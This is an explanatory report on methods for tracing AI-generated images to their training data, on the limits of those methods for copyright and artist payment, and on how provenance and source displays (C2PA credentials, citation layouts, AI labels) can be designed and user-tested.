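Searching for exact matches works on text because language models often repeat short runs of words. Image generators almost never repeat pixels, so thousands of heron photographs may have shaped the bird on Ana's poster without any of them matching it. Researchers can instead look for training images that resemble the picture, estimate influence from the model's parameters, make the model forget something and measure the change, or retrain the model without some of its data.

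### What each method costs and what it can show

#### Visual similarity

The method that needs the least computation uses a network such as CLIP or DINO, which turns a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. The software stores a list for every training picture and finds the ones closest to the output's. A search takes a fraction of a second and doesn't need the generator. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes a search of this kind that compares Stable Diffusion images with 400 million web pictures and shows a percentage next to each result. The percentages are predictions based on resemblance, though they look like shares of responsibility.

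Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, compare small patches instead of whole pictures, so their method can point to the part of a training photo that resembles, for example, a heron's wing in a generated image. The method doesn't need access to the model, so an artist could use it to investigate a closed generator, but would still need the training pictures. Similarity alone can't show that a training picture had any effect on the generated one.

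#### Gradient-based scores

These scores adapt the influence functions that researchers use for text. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, call their version TID. It estimates how much the model's noise predictions would change if developers had trained it without a given picture:

influence of picture *i* on output *o* ≈ average of (g(*o*) · G⁻¹ · g(*i*))²

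G plays much the same role as H in the text version, but g measures how the model's prediction, rather than its error, changes with each parameter. The average covers several noise levels. Because of the square, the score gives the size of a change but not its direction.

The method needs the full model, all the training pictures and a lot of computing. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) timed an earlier gradient method, DAS, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 tiny training photographs. DAS needed nearly 29 hours of preparation, then 11.6 seconds per output.

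#### Unlearning

A more direct test is to make a trained model forget one picture and see what changes. Doing this for every training picture would take too long, so most researchers make the model forget the output instead:

1. They copy the model.
2. They train the copy to get worse at removing noise from the output. In some versions, they also keep training it on the original pictures so that it forgets little else.
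3. They compare the two models' errors on every training picture. The pictures on which the copy has got much worse are the likely sources.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, score each picture like this:

score = (error after − error before) / (error after + error before)

If the error on one picture rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the score is 0.02/0.22, or about 0.09. If the error on another rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the score is only about 0.02, because the same increase counts for less when the model already handled the picture badly.

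The method assumes that forgetting works much the same in both directions. Experiments have found a correlation, but Serrà and colleagues accept that this doesn't establish cause. The method is also slow. One version took two hours to trace a single output through 100,000 training images, according to *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025).

#### Retraining

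The most trustworthy way to test whether a picture influenced a generated image is to train a new model without that picture, then generate again from the same prompt and starting noise. This test also takes the most computation. Murata and colleagues spent 207 hours retraining on CIFAR-10 to test ten groups of pictures, or about 20 hours per group. At that speed, testing all 50,000 pictures one by one would take more than a century.

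### How well the faster methods work

Serrà and colleagues checked their method by retraining. For each generated image, they identified the 2% of the training set that the method rated most influential (1,000 pictures in CIFAR-10). They removed these pictures for 20 generated images at once, up to 40% of the training data, then retrained the model and generated the images again from the same noise.

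When the researchers removed 40% of a diffusion model's training data at random, the new images were, surprisingly, nearly identical to the old ones. The comparison relies on this result, since removing the images that a good tracing method identifies should change the output much more than random removal does. The researchers score this difference on a scale where 0.5 means no better than random and 1 means perfect separation.

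Liu and colleagues used the same test to compare methods on CIFAR-10, on artworks (ArtBench-10) and on captioned photographs (MS-COCO):

| Method | Type | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | Similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DAS | Gradient | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS (Serrà and colleagues) | Unlearning | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | Gradient | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
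| TIDE | Fast imitation of TID | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Similarity does worst, but only by a small margin on the photographs. TIDE is a small network trained to reproduce TID's rankings from the generator's internal values. It traces an image in milliseconds, less time than the generator takes to make one.

Wang and colleagues note that speed matters commercially because image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, and older tracing methods could cost far more than that. Their network imitates a slower unlearning method and can trace Stable Diffusion's images in a few seconds. They could check only that it reproduced the slower method's rankings, because repeatedly retraining Stable Diffusion would have cost too much.

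### Dai and Gifford's exact test

Every score in the table is an estimate. Dai and Gifford built generators from separately trained parts. Their generators allow an exact test, because the software can switch off every part trained on a given picture. At each step of generation, it averages the noise predictions of the remaining parts.

#### How a few parts can cover many pictures

The difficulty is to remove one picture without losing any others. Suppose there are four parts, and each training picture goes to exactly two of them:

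| Training picture | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron | yes | yes | | |
| Lantern | yes | | yes | |
| River | yes | | | yes |
| Reeds | | yes | yes | |
| Boat | | yes | | yes |
| Bridge | | | yes | yes |

To remove the heron, the software switches off parts 1 and 2. Parts 3 and 4 were not trained on the heron, but together they were trained on all five other pictures. The same method works for any row, because no two pictures have the same pair of parts. A seventh picture would have to share a pair with one of these six, and the software could not then remove one without the other.

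With *n* parts, where *n* is even and each picture goes to half of them, the number of different codes is

n! / ((n/2)! × (n/2)!)

This gives 6 for 4 parts and 184,756 for 20 parts. Twenty parts would therefore be enough to make each of the 162,770 pictures in the largest training set separately removable, while 19 would allow only 92,378. A billion pictures would need at least 33 parts.

These are theoretical minimums. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), used 22 parts in most of its main ensembles and 24 in two. That still takes far less training than testing a billion pictures by retraining, which would require a billion new models.

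Switching off half the parts to remove one picture's influence also halves the model's capacity and leaves some of the remaining pictures affecting fewer parts than others. If the output still barely changes, that is strong evidence that the picture didn't matter. A large change is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the missing parts.

#### The counterfactual radius

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford made an alternative version for every unit of training data they could remove, using the same prompt and starting noise. They call the largest difference between the original and any alternative the counterfactual radius:

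radius of *y* = largest distance between *y* and any of its alternatives

If removing one artist changes a picture by 2, another by 3 and a third by 9, the radius is the largest change, 9. A small radius therefore means that no single artist in the training set had much influence on the picture.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, clothing, faces and artworks. From each ensemble they generated 25 to 100 images and averaged the radii. They measured distance both pixel by pixel and by meaning, using a version of CLIP. On both measures, the radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law:

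average radius ≈ c × N^(−k)

*N* is the number of training images, and *c* and *k* are constants fitted to the results. If *k* were ½, for example, a training set 100 times larger would cut the radius to a tenth.

The law fits pixel distance well. Training set size accounts for about 85% of the variation between ensembles on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.85). The fit is weaker for distance by meaning (R² = 0.59), so other factors matter more there. One is probably the kind of picture, since attribution declined at different rates for digits and clothing in a separate test.

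#### Removing people and artists

The unit of removal was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, every image of one person in six, and every work by one artist in two. In all three groups, the radius was much smaller for the largest training sets than for the smallest.

A model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works in its training data, the model generated a clearly different picture. A model trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture closest to Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but removing all of Jones's works from the training data left the picture largely unchanged.

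#### Could the method have caused the result?

Models trained on little data differ more from each other, so switching off parts might exaggerate the radius for small training sets. To check, Dai and Gifford trained one ordinary model on 256 handwritten digits and another on 1,024. Instead of switching off parts, they then retrained each model repeatedly, leaving out a different digit each time, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius still fell significantly from the smaller set to the larger one.

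The radius might also fall because one picture is a smaller share of 162,770 than of 256. But when the researchers divided digits into 96 groups and always removed one group, the radius still fell as the training set grew. It also fell when the models trained on every picture the same number of times, when they generated images from text prompts or category labels, and when the researchers measured differences between images in other ways.

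Of 3,731 generated digits with only black and white pixels, 14 had a radius of exactly zero, meaning they didn't depend on any single unit.

#### How often the nearest match is wrong

Dai and Gifford also tested the most common way of tracing a picture, which is to name the training image that looks most like it. They removed that image's unit from the model, generated the picture again and searched the original training images for the nearest match. If the search returned the same unit, the first attribution must have been wrong, because the model that generated the second picture had not been trained on that unit.

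A picture can also change for unrelated reasons, so they adjusted for this by removing a random unit as well:

false-attribution rate = share of matches that stay the same without the matched unit / share that stay the same without a random unit

Suppose the match stays the same for 72 of 100 pictures after removing the matched unit, and for 90 of 100 after removing a random unit. The false-attribution rate is then 72/90, or 80%.

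The measured rate rose with training set size for both kinds of distance. Paul Melcher, who has worked in photo licensing for more than twenty years, writes on Kaptur that the nearest match is almost never the real cause once a model has trained on tens of thousands of images.

Even in tiny models, the training images that most resemble an output may not be the ones that influenced it most. In the 2024 experiments, with only 384 training digits, the researchers listed the eight training images nearest to each output and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 of 1,024 outputs, compared with about 159 expected by chance. With fully retrained models, the number was 283.

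### How far the conclusion reaches

Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing an output to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's diffusion models. The evidence for this is good, but the claim is easy to overstate.

#### One unit at a time

When a candidate wins an election by 10,000 votes, removing any one ballot wouldn't change the result, even though the ballots together decide it. Similarly, a picture can depend entirely on its training set and still have a radius close to zero. The heron paragraph had the same problem on a smaller scale, because two web pages gave the same opening date and removing either one changed nothing.

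Serrà and colleagues could trace images with some success while Dai and Gifford found them untraceable because a thousand well-chosen pictures can matter together even when none of them matters individually. Dai and Gifford make this point themselves and say their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups.

#### A long extrapolation

The largest training set in the study had 162,770 images. Some commercial models have trained on about a billion, roughly 6,000 times as many. The 2024 paper extends the trend to 100 million images and predicts differences too small to see. The direction of the trend seems plausible, but nobody has run the exact test on a model of that size.

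The tests with text prompts also used photographs of celebrities, not artworks, so they don't cover the request that worries artists most, a picture in the style of a named artist. If developers removed all of an artist's works and every caption with the artist's name from the training data, a model might barely associate the name with a style, and the picture could change a great deal.

#### Copies of the same work

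Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because the important features occur repeatedly in the training data. If they are right, removing duplicates, which developers usually do to reduce memorisation, might also make outputs easier to trace. Language models would probably have the same problem, since the repetition is in the data rather than the model.

Repetition matters most for famous works. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), a column in *The Art Newspaper*, discusses whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if developers removed all of Hockney's works from its training data. Dai calls such cases speculative, but says it could happen if the data still contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other pictures. Melcher makes a similar point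 about the *Mona Lisa*. If an output is recognisably that painting, the information must have come from the training data, and removing one file doesn't remove the reproductions, crops and descriptions. The Hockney lookalike would have a small radius even though it derived almost entirely from Hockney's work.

#### Memorised pictures

Averages also don't show the rare cases in which a model produces a near-identical copy of a training image. Earlier research found that models trained on around a billion images do this in about one output per million. At that rate, a service that makes ten million images a day would produce about ten such copies.

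Outputs that nearly copy a training image are the easiest to trace. Visual similarity is usually enough, because two people are unlikely to produce the same detailed photograph independently. If the training set contains several copies, the search may not identify which file the model learned from, but for credit, the work's creator usually matters more than the file. A service could therefore compare each output with its training set and alert the user only when the match is nearly exact.

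### Tracing to groups and styles

Even if an image can't be traced to single artists, it might be traceable to larger groups of training images. For each group, such as an artistic style, Murata and colleagues at Sony AI copy a trained generator and make the copy forget that group while keeping the rest. They then compare how well the full model and each copy account for a given output. If the copy without Abstractionism does much worse, that style probably contributed. They can reuse the same copies for every later output.

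The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, further trained on 60 styles. Sixteen reference models each repeated that extra training with a different style left out. The paper's method chose the same top style as the reference models for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity and about 6% for guessing. A method that makes the model forget the output and ranks individual pictures scored 4.7%, so adding up scores for single pictures is a poor way to credit a style. The paper's whole procedure took about nine hours, compared with 46 for the reference models.

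On CIFAR-10's ten categories, where the groups are easier to separate, the method agreed with full retraining on 72.7% of images. It took two hours, while retraining took 208.

These results are useful but have two weaknesses. The Stable Diffusion reference models left out a style only during the extra training, so they kept anything the base model had already learned about similar art. The method also always ranks one style first, even if removing it would make no visible difference. Before naming styles to users, a company would need to set a minimum effect below which the software names none.

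The newest work tries to separate the things a training picture can contribute. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) run the model twice on the same noisy picture, changing only one element of the prompt, such as the style. The difference in the model's internal values between the two runs represents that element, and the software looks for training pictures that produce similar differences. For Ana's poster, this could give one list of pictures for the heron and another for the watercolour look.

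In a simple test, researchers trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles. The training picture the software ranked highest had the right shape or colour about 91% of the time. This figure measures whether the software found pictures with the right feature, not whether removing them would change the output.

### What counts as proof of copying

In the United States, copyright owners usually have to prove copying indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. Dai and Gifford suggest that an untraceable output appears to disprove access, because the model would have made the same picture without the work. They also describe how to produce such outputs on purpose, by generating pictures until one has a small enough radius. In MIT's account of the study, Gifford presents this as something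 companies need to do to show that their outputs don't derive from individual works. Melcher objects that a company could then treat training on everyone's pictures at once as a form of compliance.

Dai sees the irony, telling Yavuz that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

The argument about access looks weak. Access normally means a reasonable opportunity to see a work, and a developer who put the work in the training set clearly had one. A small radius shows only that this particular file made no difference. As the Hockney example shows, that may not be enough, since copyright law generally treats copying from a copy as copying. Calculating the radius exactly also requires an ensemble built for the purpose, and most commercial generators are not built that way. Claims about the copies that developers make during training are unaffected, because they don't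 depend on any output.

The lack of reliable attribution also hurts artists. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted by MIT, says that reliable attribution would have shown whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, and that courts will need other ways to decide. Melcher advises creators to stop building cases on resemblance. That is good advice for someone whose best evidence is that a generated landscape has the same mood as their own, but it goes too far for near copies, because the false-attribution rate covers ordinary outputs, whose nearest match may be only loosely similar.

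Melcher recommends economic evidence instead, such as records of falling licence fees. In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated works counts against fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup rejected the idea. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that this kind of market harm will often decide such cases, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not made the argument or gathered the evidence.

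### Paying artists by contribution

Several companies that train on licensed pictures have promised to share money with the people who made them. Most of the early schemes avoided measuring influence:

- Shutterstock announced a fund in 2022 that pays contributors according to how much of their material is in the datasets it licenses.
- Adobe's first bonus for its Firefly generator, in 2023, depended on how many approved pictures a contributor had in Adobe Stock and how often customers had licensed them over a year.
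- Getty Images said in 2023 that it would divide revenue from its generator partly by the number of files and partly by each contributor's ordinary licensing income.
- Bria, which also trains on licensed pictures, has promised to pay according to how much a contributor's pictures influence each output.

The simplest version of the first three rules is

payment to an artist = pool × (artist's pictures / all pictures)

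If the pool is €100,000 and the dataset has 100 million pictures, an artist with 200 of them gets 20 cents, an amount anyone with the dataset can check. Dai and Gifford observe that attributing every output to the whole training set is always correct if the set counts as one unit. Paying by dataset membership follows the same logic.

If a company pays by influence instead, an artist whose work shapes many outputs should earn more than one whose pictures nobody uses. But when a model has trained on a very large dataset, removing any one artist's work may barely change an output. Suppose removing one artist's work changes Ana's poster by 0.002 and removing another's changes it by 0.001, on a scale where nobody notices a difference below 0.1. A formula that splits the money in proportion to these numbers would pay the first artist twice as much, even though both changes may be random.

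The choice of method could also change who gets paid. Serrà and colleagues found that almost no two methods shared more than 35% of their top-ranked pictures. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores "alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation". Serrà and colleagues suggest royalties for generated music as one use of this research, but those would run into the same difficulties.

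A company could instead pay the artists whose pictures most resemble the output, without claiming that those pictures influenced it. This makes some sense, because those artists are probably the ones who lose customers to the output. But the company should then describe the money as compensation for competition, and it would need a rule for artists who imitate others.

The third option is to pay artists when a user supplies their work or names them. When Ana uploads the watercolour, the service can identify the file and pay its maker a fixed fee, if someone has recorded the artist's name. It could also pay a living artist named in a prompt. Users could avoid the fee by describing the painting instead, and artists would earn nothing for paintings that appear only in the training set.

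| Payment rule | What the company needs to know | What the watercolour's artist receives | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset membership | Which pictures it trained on and who made them | A tiny share, if the painting is in the training set | Ignores how people use the generator |
| Influence on each output | The model, the training data and a reliable tracing method | An amount that depends on the method | Scores for single artists may be mostly noise |
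| Named reference | Which file the user uploaded and who made it | A fee for each use | Pays nothing for training |

Combining these rules would cover more people than any one of them. Membership payments could compensate everyone whose work went into training, and reference fees could reward those whose work a user chose. Influence scores might help divide money between large groups, such as picture libraries, if further tests confirm they work at that level. Near copies need separate treatment, because the company can identify the copied work and should probably not deliver the picture without permission.

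Melcher adds that the largest part of such a scheme requires the developer to record who made each picture, and on what terms, before training begins.

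## Showing the trail so that people use it

A company can log every reference image and web page and still leave viewers unsure where an output came from, because a record helps only people who open it and read it correctly. The designer must choose how much to show at first glance, what form the rest should take and how to word it. Researchers have tested all of these choices on users, though often in small studies with made-up posts.

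### How much to show at first glance

C2PA recommends four levels of display for Content Credentials, so that viewers get more detail only if they ask for it:

1. An icon or a few words next to the picture show that it has a record.
2. A short summary gives the signer, the time, how the file began and whether AI was involved.
3. The full history lists the edits and the ingredients.
4. An expert view, usually in a separate tool, gives journalists, lawyers and forensic analysts all the technical data.

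Under this scheme, the watercolour behind Ana's poster would first appear on level 3, with the other ingredients. Most viewers would probably never reach that level.

The largest body of evidence on clicking comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which covers the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. On search pages with an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The objection is partly fair for the comparison between 8% and 15%, because long searches and questions produce summaries more often, and people may click less after those anyway. Pew also counted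 only the first three links in each summary, so 1% may be too low, but the true figure is unlikely to be high.

Chatbot users don't check references much more. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction was high on nearly every system, including one with less accurate references.

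A panel that few people open can still be useful, since the watercolour's artist may need it in a dispute. But anything every viewer should know has to be visible without a click, including, for Ana's poster, that another person's painting was used to make it. C2PA's levels are only recommendations, so her app can move the mention of the painting up to level 1.

But the app doesn't control what a platform shows. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) follows one AI picture with Content Credentials across five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader chose to add one. If Ana wants viewers to see the artist's name everywhere, she should put it in the caption or on the poster.

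### What form to use

#### Sources next to text

Chatbots can show sources in footnotes, pop-up cards, a side panel or a list that opens on request. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four such layouts. They asked 372 people to write a short essay with at least four citations, using a chatbot that searched the web. One group had a collapsed list, another had cards that appeared on hovering, a third had cards at the end of each answer, and a fourth had a sidebar with each card aligned with its citation.

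People with the sidebar hovered over an average of 33 cards, compared with 5 or 6 for the collapsed list and the hover cards. But the collapsed list led to the most reading sessions, about 4.5 per person, while the other layouts led to between 1.2 and 2.6. In every group, people clicked through to a source less than once per question on average.

The sidebar's benefit depended on the number of citations. He and Liu had a language model score the essays, and their regression for combining several sources gives the sidebar a penalty of 1.53 and a gain of 0.07 per citation, relative to the collapsed list. The sidebar therefore comes out ahead above roughly

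1.53 / 0.07 ≈ 22 citations

The chatbot displayed about 26 per person. A paragraph with two sources, like the one about herons, doesn't need a sidebar, but a long research report might. None of the layouts had a detectable effect on trust. Participants watched a tutorial and had to cite sources, so ordinary users would probably look at the sources less.

#### Marks on the work itself

For *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) built a text editor that colours AI-written text orange and links it to the prompt that produced it. A timeline shows when the writer typed and when they prompted the model, and a pie chart shows how much of the text came from the writer and how much from the model. Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with this editor and 20 minutes on another with a plain chatbot interface.

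The model's wording made up 13.66% of the finished text with the plain interface and 3.48% with the highlighting, although the writers sent about as many prompts with both. Some of this drop may be rewording, because the orange highlighting disappears when a writer edits a passage, and one writer said the colour encouraged this. Writers could mark such passages green, for "AI-influenced", and they marked another 2.99% of the text this way.

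The writers also felt more comfortable publishing the story under their own name (4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.39) and found the tool much better for explaining their use of AI to others (6.31, compared with 3.14). One writer would share the highlights and the timeline but not the percentages, because they feared readers would reduce the story to a single number. This seems a good reason to leave the percentages out of the public display.

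For pictures, C2PA suggests highlighting the region that changed, since a word like "cropped" doesn't show whether the edit altered the meaning. Where it can, the software should use its own log to mark that region rather than rely on the creator. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) asked 15 creators to mark the AI-made areas of a fully generated picture of an airstrike. Six marked nearly all of it, three marked part of it and six marked nothing.

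#### Trees of versions

A list works for a picture with one line of edits, but people exploring ideas often go back and branch off from earlier versions. *PromptMap* (2025) describes how people who work with image generators lose track of earlier attempts, and how a flat list of prompts separates the versions they want to compare. *RaivenTracks* (2026) adds a tree of versions to a tool that makes charts through conversation. Its pilot had three researchers and no comparison group, so it offers design ideas but no evidence that trees help. In *Branching Visual Inquiry in a Generative Visual Browser*, Shi, Wang and DiFranzo (2026) analyse eight of their own sessions with a tool that generates illustrated pages, and they also call for lasting records of the paths users take.

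All three concern people retracing their own steps. A stranger looking at Ben's winter picture instead needs to find out whose work it came from. The tree shown to strangers should therefore merge one person's consecutive edits into a single step and keep other people's works visible.

### What wording to use

The words next to a source tell viewers how it relates to the output, and a developer can easily promise more than the evidence shows:

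| Wording | Meaning | Evidence the service needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used | The file or page went into this generation | A log entry |
| Based on | Something of the source survives in the output | The user opened the file in order to change it, or the result is clearly different without the source |
| Matches | The two have the same words or nearly the same pixels | A direct comparison that shows the matching part |
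| Resembles | The two look or read alike | A similarity score |
| Supports | The page states what the sentence states | The passage, checked against the sentence |

Ana's app can safely label the watercolour "used" because it logged the upload. To justify "based on", it could generate the picture again with the same prompt and seed but without the watercolour, and compare the two pictures. "Matches" doesn't show which of two works came first, or that the model learned the words from that particular document. "Resembles" is the weakest of the five, since the training picture that looks most like an output is usually not the one that influenced it. A company that lists lookalikes under the heading "Sources" therefore implies that they influenced the output, which a resemblance doesn't show.

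The display also has to separate what software recorded from what a person typed, because people's entries can be unreliable. C2PA suggests labels such as "Entered by the creator". In LeeYouk's study, all 15 creators received the same description of how AI had altered a photograph of graves, but they filed it under seven different techniques. Six chose colour recalibration, and two chose audio cleanup, which doesn't apply to a still picture. Another image came with no original, but nine creators attached a source picture to it.

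Counts need the same care. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tests a display that reads "5/5 Claims Verified". A reader can't tell whether the software found five pages that state the claims or five that only mention the topic. "Each claim has a supporting passage" would be clearer, if true.

### A display for Ana's poster

On the festival's website, the four levels could look like this:

| Level | What viewers see |
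| --- | --- |
| First glance | "Picture generated with AI, lettering by Ana. Uses a watercolour by [artist's name]." |
| Summary | A small preview of the watercolour with a link to the artist's page, and the note "Used as a style reference. Ana entered the artist's name." A second line reads "AI replaced the lower right corner." A third reads "This record does not show which training pictures shaped the poster." |
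| Full history | Three steps (generated, corner replaced, lettering added), a button that outlines the corner on the poster, and the prompts if Ana agreed to publish them |
| Expert view | The signed manifest with its hashes, seeds and settings |

The history can show the version with the boat only if the app saved that picture. If it didn't, the app should describe the change in words instead of recreating the draft.

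The summary of Ben's picture should also cover the history before his edit. C2PA notes that earlier displays summarised only the newest manifest, which can hide important parts of the history. For Ben's file, such a summary would show that he opened a picture and changed it with AI, but would leave out the watercolour. A better first line is "Edited with AI from a poster by Ana, which used a watercolour by [artist's name]." If ten more people remix the picture, the line could name the latest parent and the watercolour, and shorten the steps between them to "and 10 other versions".

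### A display for the heron paragraph

Because so few readers open sources, the warnings belong in the text itself:

| Sentence | Mark after it | What opens on hovering or tapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This year's nest count | "Newspaper" | The sentence with the count, and the date the software fetched the page |
| Opening date of the treatment works | "Water authority" | The line with the date, and a link to a stored copy |
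| Cleaner water brought the herons back | "No supporting passage found" | A note that each page gives a related fact but neither names a cause |
| Herons usually nest in colonies | "Not in the pages read" | A note that the chatbot added this without a source |

The publisher's name is more useful than a bare number, because readers who never click still learn who published the claim. The mark on the last sentence describes only what the service can check. "From training data" is probably also true, but the log doesn't prove it. Both warnings depend on automatically comparing sentences with passages, so the service should measure how often that comparison is wrong before relying on it.

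Copied text should keep the warnings too, so the copy button could add the line "No source found for sentences 3 and 4" below the page addresses.

### How a display can mislead

#### Sources that lend false confidence

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For about half of the people who saw citations, the software replaced the links with ones from other people's questions.

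Answers without citations averaged 7.73, answers with one averaged 8.10 and answers with five averaged 8.17. After adjusting for the participants' backgrounds, a citation added 0.394 points, but a random citation lost 0.268 of that gain. An irrelevant link therefore still raised the score slightly, by about 0.13 points, when it should have lowered it. People hovered over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), so most had no chance to notice that a link was irrelevant.

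Showing the evidence in more detail may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study with 26 participants, a display that set out evidence claim by claim lowered people's trust in the model but didn't significantly change how much they relied on its answers. Time pressure is one possible reason, since the participants had to learn a new interface while writing.

A developer can test whether people use the source links by secretly replacing some good links with irrelevant ones. If ratings barely change, people aren't using the links.

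#### A badge that discredits an honest edit

Telling people that AI was involved usually lowers their opinion of a work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It also describes a study in which 565 people rated paintings lower when they were labelled "AI-generated" than when the same paintings were labelled "human-created". *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a UK experiment in which the label's broader effects were limited.

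The penalty is hardest to justify when AI did very little. One magazine creator whom LeeYouk interviewed had not disclosed using AI to extend pictures to fit a page layout, because viewers might assume the whole post was AI-made. C2PA criticises the phrase "Made with AI" for this ambiguity. Saying which part AI changed should help, but it won't always restore trust, and sometimes it shouldn't. In LeeYouk's test with 15 viewers, 26 of 135 ratings showed comfort with the disclosure but low trust in the picture. One viewer trusted a photograph of graves less because the AI edit seemed unnecessary, which is a reasonable response to a news picture.

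The sign of failure is that viewers of a lightly edited photograph say AI made all of it.

#### Missing records that look like proof

When only some posts carry a warning, people find the others more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. LeeYouk describes a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which found that AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures.

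Reassuring labels make this worse. LeeYouk's prototype displays "No AI involvement detected" when neither the creator nor a detector reports any. In LeeYouk's tests, the detector caught 73% of fully generated pictures but only 35% of partly edited ones, so about two thirds of undisclosed partial edits would get the reassuring label. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of a file without credentials as unresolved. A label could read, "No record found. This picture may or may not be AI-made."

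#### Faulty records that look like lies

The opposite mistake is to distrust a genuine picture because its record has a gap. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Participants rated each item on a five-point scale, then again with a C2PA-style panel attached.

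The panels reduced belief in the false claims attached to deceptive composites by 0.82 to 0.92 points. But trust in two genuine pictures fell further when the panel described the record as "incomplete" or "invalid" than when people saw an ordinary panel. The extra drop was 1.13 points for "invalid", on a news picture, and 0.48 for "incomplete", on the other picture. Many participants asked for red and green colours, which would probably add to the confusion between a sound record and a true picture.

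Some of this confusion starts outside the display. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* blames promotional material that overstates what C2PA can do.

A neutral explanation, such as "Someone edited this picture in a program that does not save its changes," would be better than a one-word verdict. For records with a broken structure, C2PA suggests either showing a short error message or hiding the record. The message is safer because hiding the record makes the file look as if it never had one.

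#### Histories too long to follow

Feng and colleagues limited their panels to two or three records because people in the pilot tests found longer ones confusing. Real files may contain dozens of records, so viewers could open the history, scroll through it and still be unable to name the parent picture. Counting how often people open the panel would miss this problem, or even make the panel look successful.

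### An acceptance test

Asking people whether they understand a display isn't enough. Feng and colleagues' participants rated their own understanding at 4.11 out of 5, yet many confused the state of the record with the truthfulness of the picture. A better test is to ask viewers the four questions about one output (its tool, inputs, earlier versions and training works) and compare their answers with the full log.

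For every question, viewers can also answer "the record doesn't show this". The tester separately counts right answers, wrong answers, and correct uses of this option. Choosing it when the record does contain the answer counts as wrong.

Suppose 50 people see Ben's picture with the display described above, and answer like this:

| Question | What the record shows | Right | Rightly "does not tell" | Wrong |
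| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Ben's generator | 43 | – | 7 |
| Inputs | Ben's prompt and, one step back, the watercolour | 31 | – | 19 |
| Earlier versions | Ana's poster | 38 | – | 12 |
| Training works | Nothing | – | 22 | 28 |

Twenty-eight of the 50 got the last question wrong, but a single score of 134 out of 200, or 67%, would make the results look acceptable. If most of the 28 named the watercolour, they mistook a reference image for training data, and the designer should rewrite that line. If most answered "none", they took the lack of information as evidence that no training work mattered.

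Each version should go to a separate group, because people who see one version learn what to look for in the others. One group should get the full display, another a plain "AI-generated" badge, and a third the same picture with its record removed. For the third group, the right answer to all four questions is "the record does not tell", and anyone who answers that a person painted the picture has taken the missing record as proof of that. For the heron paragraph, the tester can ask the question about inputs for each sentence in turn, and check whether readers notice that no page supports the claim about cleaner water.

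Fifty people per group is enough to find serious misunderstandings but not to choose between similar designs. With 50 viewers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%, a developer needs about 390 people in each group.

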